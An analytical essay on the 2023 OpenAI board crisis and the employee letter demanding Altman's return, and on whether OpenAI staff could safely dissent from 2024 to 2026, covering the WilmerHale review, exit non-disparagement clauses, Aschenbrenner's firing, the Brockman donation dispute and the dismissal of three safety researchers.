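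Shortly before the letter became public, Sutskever posted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and had never intended to harm OpenAI, Fortune (2023) reported. By signing the letter, he demanded his own resignation as a director. He later testified that he had believed OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Fortune (2026) reported that he gave the same explanation at the trial. "I felt like I put my life into it", he told the court, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

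His post expressed regret but did not say that his memos were wrong. At the trial he still defended his support for the dismissal, arguing that executives without correct information cannot achieve a great goal. He criticised how the dismissal was carried out, saying that inexperienced directors had rushed it and accepted legal advice that "wasn't very good". On this evidence, his opinion of Altman stayed much the same, but he came to expect far more harm from removing Altman, which is not preference falsification.

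### Why the directors did not reveal who had complained

Staff might have judged the dismissal differently if they had known that Murati and Sutskever had supplied much of the evidence. In a passage that the blogger Manton Reece quotes from her book on Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey writes that the directors felt they "couldn't divulge" Murati's part. They had counted on her to calm employees while they looked for a permanent chief executive, but she helped lead the revolt.

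The directors depended on Murati as a witness but felt unable to name her. Naming her without her consent would have betrayed a confidence, exposed her to Altman, who might return (and later did), and discouraged other employees from confiding in directors. Murati could have solved this problem by speaking for herself, but Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the board had mattered.

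Confidentiality explains the directors' silence about Murati better than their silence on other matters. They could have described incidents they knew about first-hand, such as their discovery that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, without exposing any employee. Legal caution was probably part of the reason they did not. Their silence left Lightcap and other executives who wanted Altman back to do the explaining. Investors got no clearer an account than staff did. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour.

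### Why people signed

The best evidence of loyalty to Altman comes from the people who acted before there was a letter. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned on Friday, when Microsoft had not yet offered anyone a job and nobody could know that Altman would return. Posting a heart on X two days later was much less risky and is weaker evidence. Some employees may have signed the letter without feeling loyal to Altman, because anyone angry at the directors could agree with most of it. Frustration at the lack of explanation was widespread, and even someone who had never met Altman could share it.

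Employees had reason to fear that OpenAI would collapse, because it had lost its president and several leading researchers and its investors were in revolt. But by Monday the greatest danger was that its staff would leave, as the signers were threatening to do. Each person who signed to save the company therefore made its collapse more likely if the directors refused. Toner described the choice as either "Control Z", meaning undoing the dismissal, or watching the company fall apart.

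Employees also had a financial reason to sign. Within hours of Altman's dismissal, Thrive suspended its planned purchase of employees' stakes and suggested that it would complete the deal only if he returned. The published totals do not show how many people signed for that reason. Comparing the signing rates of longer-serving staff, who could sell, and recent hires, who could not, would be more informative.

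Microsoft's offer mattered mainly because it made the threat to leave believable. Employees could sign without facing unemployment, and the directors could no longer assume that people would stay for lack of other jobs. Other companies were recruiting too. Mustafa Suleyman, the founder of the AI start-up Inflection, publicly invited OpenAI's staff to "come run with us". On Monday, Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support so that researchers would not go to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, or to Elon Musk.

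Few signers seem to have wanted the Microsoft jobs. Business Insider reported in December 2023 that many did not want to work there, and that one employee considered the threat to leave a bluff. This fits their financial incentives. A mass departure would have wrecked the value of the stakes that staff hoped to sell, so signing served their interests only if the directors gave in.

### Those who hesitated

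Some employees who held back received calls and messages from colleagues imploring them to sign the letter, according to the New Yorker. These appeals were not necessarily threats, since the colleagues may have sincerely believed that the company was about to collapse. But the recipients still learned that others had noticed their names were missing.

Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that staff had been led to believe they had only two options: Altman's immediate return with a new board of his choosing, or the destruction of the company. She also said that people were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics, and feared he would make their lives miserable if he stayed in power. Her first point matches what Sutskever said the executives told the board. The second is harder to confirm because Toner was describing other people's fears, had an interest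 in explaining why staff had rejected her decision, and did not identify anyone who had signed out of fear.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, was one of the few who did not sign. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI #8* that Aschenbrenner agreed the directors should resign, but objected that the letter did not call for the new board to be independent. Aschenbrenner also said there was pressure to sign. His refusal therefore did not mean that he supported the old board, and whether other employees refused or signed is an equally poor guide to their opinion of Altman.

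The employees did ask for two "lead independent directors", which may make his objection seem odd, but they put no such condition on the other seats. They also required the board to reinstate Altman, so the new directors could not decide whether he should have the job. Events gave the objection some support. Altman texted Nadella a proposed board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with Taylor to handle the investigation of Altman. According to WIRED, Nadella testified that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and objected to at least two, though he described this input as suggestions.

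The total is weak evidence of private opinion, as an example with invented signing rates shows. In this example, doubters are employees who privately did not want the letter to succeed, and supporters are everyone else. If 99% of supporters signed, and the pressure was strong enough to make 90% of doubters sign too, then for the total to be 97%, the share of doubters, *d*, must satisfy 0.99(1 − *d*) + 0.90*d* = 0.97, which makes *d* about 22%. In a workforce of 770, about 171 people would be doubters, and about 154 of them would have signed.

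If the pressure were weaker and only half the doubters signed, the same 97% total would imply that doubters made up about 4% of the staff, or 31 people. In both cases, 23 employees did not sign.

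## Speaking up at OpenAI after Altman's return, 2024 to 2026

Altman returned to running OpenAI before anyone outside the old board had examined the complaints against him. In December, OpenAI (2023) announced that two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, had interviewed several law firms and chosen WilmerHale for the task.

### The WilmerHale review

Over three months, WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of witnesses, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked at the management and governance problems that people had brought to the old board and others the lawyers identified. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

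The dismissal could still have been justified despite this finding, because a board may dismiss a chief executive for conduct that doesn't require dismissal. The finding also leaves open whether Altman lied. The lawyers concluded that the directors' announcement about his lack of candour "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This supports the view that the directors were sincere, but not necessarily that they judged him correctly.

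The lawyers also found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. This is hard to reconcile with McCauley's testimony that several of the board's reasons involved safety procedures, unless an untrue statement about a safety review counts only as a problem of trust. Someone who read only the summary would not learn that safety reviews were involved.

OpenAI published only the summary. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had submitted a report, and PYMNTS later wrote that the company had not made it public. But The New Yorker found that no written report existed, because WilmerHale had given its findings to Taylor and Summers orally. The exhibits that Musk's lawyers asked the court to exclude before the 2026 trial weakly support The New Yorker's account. They included the board's resolutions and the press release but no report, though OpenAI might have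 withheld one as privileged. Without a written report, employees who gave evidence cannot check how the lawyers understood or weighed it.

Taylor and Summers defended the review as external and thorough. They had joined at the old board's request, had played no part in the dismissal, and wrote that their first step was to commission the review. But Altman himself had proposed Taylor to handle the investigation, and the board that received the findings had already reinstated him. People close to the inquiry told the New Yorker that it seemed designed to limit transparency. Musk's lawyers called OpenAI's account of the findings one-sided.

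In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that "a prominent law firm conducted an independent investigation upon which OpenAI relied". She excluded that claim because jurors could not weigh it without a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself, and she did not decide whether the investigation had been independent. She also excluded a former executive's social media posts of 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving. She did not name him, but Jan Leike wrote that day that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

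According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the trial ended without a ruling on Altman's honesty because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted that finding and dismissed his claims.

### OpenAI's answer to Toner

When Toner explained on The TED AI Show in May 2024 why the board had fired Altman, the programme also included a reply from Taylor. He said he was disappointed that she kept revisiting the matter, cited the WilmerHale findings, and added that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement and the old board's resignation.

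The percentage Taylor cited is roughly right, but it doesn't rebut Toner's claim that Altman had withheld information from directors and misled them. Most employees had no way of knowing whether that was true. They had spoken during a crisis, with less information than Toner had.

Taylor and Summers replied at greater length in The Economist, where Toner and McCauley had just argued that AI companies could not be trusted to regulate themselves. Taylor and Summers wrote that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues", as quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). This is first-hand evidence, but it concerns a period when Altman had good reason to be careful with directors.

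The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, called the article an attack on a straw man because the old board had complained about Altman's candour and had never claimed an immediate safety threat. He is right about the November 2023 announcement, but Toner and McCauley had since connected the dismissal to safety themselves, so Taylor and Summers had some reason to address it.

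### The price of criticising a former employer

Earlier that May, the journalist Kelsey Piper had reported in Vox that OpenAI gave departing employees a release to sign, in which they promised never to criticise the company and to keep that promise secret. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel their vested profit participation units and exclude them from future tender offers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and accepted that he might lose his units, which he said made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Jacob Hilton, another researcher, had signed a year earlier and later wrote that he did so only to keep his vested stake. In an apology quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman said that OpenAI had "never clawed anything back" and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel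 vested units. His signature makes him responsible for the clause even if he had not read it.

OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Hilton wrote that the company had contacted him to release him.

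The threat to cancel people's units could work even if the company never carried it out. In Hirschman's scheme, leaving should make it easier to criticize an employer, because the employer no longer controls the critic's job. OpenAI's terms removed that advantage, so the silence of former staff before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content. However, the terms probably had little effect on the employee letter, since people generally discovered them only when they left.

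In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Hilton and 11 others published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay;
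- to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against employees who disclose confidential information about risks publicly after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it valued rigorous debate and pointed to its new anonymous hotline. The hotline met only part of the second request, because reports went to the company and not to regulators or an outside body.

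All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Seven months earlier, more than 700 of their colleagues had signed a letter threatening to quit. Four people are too few to represent the staff, but the contrast fits the idea that criticising a company the chief executive runs is riskier than demanding his return.

### Did OpenAI push out those who had not signed?

Leopold Aschenbrenner is the best-known case for the claim that OpenAI punished dissent after Altman's return. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, about five months after he declined to sign the employee letter, and accused him of leaking information. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, he said the alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he had shared with three outside researchers after removing what he thought was sensitive. He said OpenAI objected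 to a line about its planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner also attributed his dismissal to a memo he had shared with directors, which warned that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI warned him for sharing it and later told him that the memo was why it had fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said that the concerns he had raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his departure.

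He also said that a company lawyer had asked him whether his team was loyal and what he had been doing during the board crisis. If so, someone at OpenAI still thought in 2024 that his conduct during the crisis was relevant. But this is his own account, and the company had at least two other reasons to be displeased with him. His case is better evidence of the risk of complaining to the board than of the risk of refusing to sign.

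The wider claim remains unproven because testing it would require comparing departures among signers and non-signers, and no complete list of the 23 or so non-signers is public. If a fifth of OpenAI's employees left each year for ordinary reasons, four or five of the 23 would leave in the first year by chance. Chance would become an unlikely explanation only at about nine departures. Leading signers also left, including Sutskever in May 2024 and Murati that September.

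### Did staff have a strong voice?

One reading of November 2023 is that OpenAI's employees used their unusual power over their leaders. An episode from 2017 supports this reading. The New Yorker reported that executives considered raising money by having rival world powers bid against one another for OpenAI's technology, and dropped the plan after several employees talked of quitting. OpenAI said that people had only batted ideas around.

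Employees prevailed again in 2026, this time against Greg Brockman, one of the two men whose reinstatement they had demanded in 2023. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums). According to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, the group campaigned against candidates who favoured stricter AI regulation, and Brockman reportedly withdrew his support. In August, Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, reported that employees' own political donations were closer to Anthropic's position than to that of OpenAI's leaders.

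Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, used Slack messages to reconstruct the dispute from 1 June, when Jason Kwon, by then chief strategy officer, showed staff a draft blog post on AI policy and politics. By the end of September, Brockman had told employees that he had no plans to pay the second $25 million. He called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. According to the headline of Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), he retreated for fear that talented staff would leave for Anthropic. Both explanations could be true, since a dispute that makes staff think of leaving is also a distraction.

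In 2017, 2023 and 2026, leaders had reason to think that employees they needed might leave. Employees without that leverage had less success. Leike's team did not get the computing power it had asked for. According to The Mendocino Voice, Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for artificial general intelligence, testified that she had worried the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' safety experience. At the end of 2024, the company told her it was dissolving her team. Members could look for other jobs inside OpenAI, but she found none that would let her continue the work, and left.

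Staff therefore had a lot of influence when many of them, or a few who were hard to replace, wanted the same thing. We can infer little from that about whether a single employee could safely complain.

### Was it safe only to support the chief executive?

A second reading is that the employee letter only looked like free speech, because its signers were backing the boss. If employees could speak safely only in support of the boss, those who pressed Brockman, who was close to Altman, would be expected to face punishment. The published accounts of that dispute mention no reprisals. However, the dispute did not threaten Altman's job, and the money involved was Brockman's own.

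Josh Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, testified about an older example of dissent. At a staff meeting in February 2018, he challenged Musk's plan to build artificial general intelligence quickly, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues then gave him a golden jackass trophy and urged him in the inscription never to stop being a jackass "for safety", KTVU reported. The story suggests that staff admired dissent, but Musk was leaving OpenAI and had little power to punish Achiam.

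On 1 October 2026, within a day of the first reports of Brockman's retreat, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI later told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the specific violations. OpenAI denied that it had dismissed them for raising concerns and called the matter a "breach of trust", according to AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

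Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an outside research organisation that was auditing OpenAI's handling of a hack involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He said that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR.
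- Wang still had access to an executive's email after doing recruitment work. She had asked the IT department to remove it, accidentally opened a sensitive message, and reported this to the executive within minutes.
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring. He said that he had consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material.

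They also denied leaking information to The Information for an article about a less easily monitored model design.

The three dismissed employees wrote that, until the week of their dismissal, employees "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly". This counts against the idea that all dissent was dangerous, especially because the three had a grievance against the company. But none of them worked at OpenAI during the 2023 crisis, so they did not witness conditions then. They also had a reason to praise the old culture, since they were asking OpenAI to restore it.

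Korbak and Balesni, like Aschenbrenner, had shared material with outsiders in ways they considered normal, and OpenAI treated its dispute with them as one about confidentiality. A company can legitimately dismiss a critic for mishandling information. To judge whether confidentiality was a pretext, one would need to know whether OpenAI tolerated similar conduct from employees who had not raised concerns. The three researchers said the company was still developing its rules during the investigation. If so, a cautious employee might stop talking to outside experts even if OpenAI never meant to punish dissent.

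The evidence better supports a narrower reading, in which employees could oppose their leaders with little apparent risk if they did so as a large group or on a matter such as political donations. The people who lost their jobs were individuals who worked with sensitive information, and people in that position are also the most likely to notice a safety problem.

### Did secrecy leave staff unable to judge?

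A third view is that the directors protected the people who had complained but left everyone else without the evidence to judge the dismissal. Their silence also made it easier for Altman's side to give employees its own account. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

The Brockman dispute shows how differently staff could act when they knew the facts. The donation was public, and employees could read about the super PAC's campaigns. They argued for months over one decision, and the dispute ended with Brockman keeping his job and withholding half the money.

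After the three dismissals, it was OpenAI's leaders who withheld details. Employees exchanged rumours, including one about a confidential board memo that the dismissed researchers said nobody had raised with them. Confidentiality can protect an employee's privacy, as it protected Murati in 2023, but these three wanted the matter discussed openly and asked OpenAI to share their letter widely inside the company. They ended the letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people," the slogan that staff had posted in support of Altman in 2023.

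The main problem with this view is that Murati and Sutskever knew more about the complaints than almost anyone and still signed the employee letter. More information might have persuaded some colleagues that the directors had a case, but not that removing Altman was worth the collapse of the company. Secrecy explains much of the anger at the board, but perhaps less of the demand for Altman's return.

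### Had pay set staff against the mission?

A fourth interpretation is that by 2023 OpenAI's employees had too much money at stake to accept a board that could put the mission first. The timing of the tender offer makes this plausible, and the exit agreements show that the company's pay could discourage criticism directly. Hilton himself gave a financial reason for signing his agreement, which is unusually clear evidence of such a motive.

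The other cases don't fit so well. Employees talked of quitting in 2017, before OpenAI had profit participation units, so they could threaten to leave without a stake to protect. In 2026, they pressed Brockman to stop funding a campaign against regulation that might have cost the company money. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees also signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition that July asking for government help to deliberately pace AI development. Such pacing could also reduce the value of their stakes.

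Supporting the directors in November 2023 had threatened an imminent payment, but none of these later positions did. Brockman could withhold his donation without affecting OpenAI's valuation, and signing the petition did not by itself slow development. Pay may therefore have let employees care about the mission in general while making them much less willing to defend it when doing so endangered the company. Kokotajlo did accept a financial loss, but his refusal to sign put only his own money at risk, not his colleagues' stakes.
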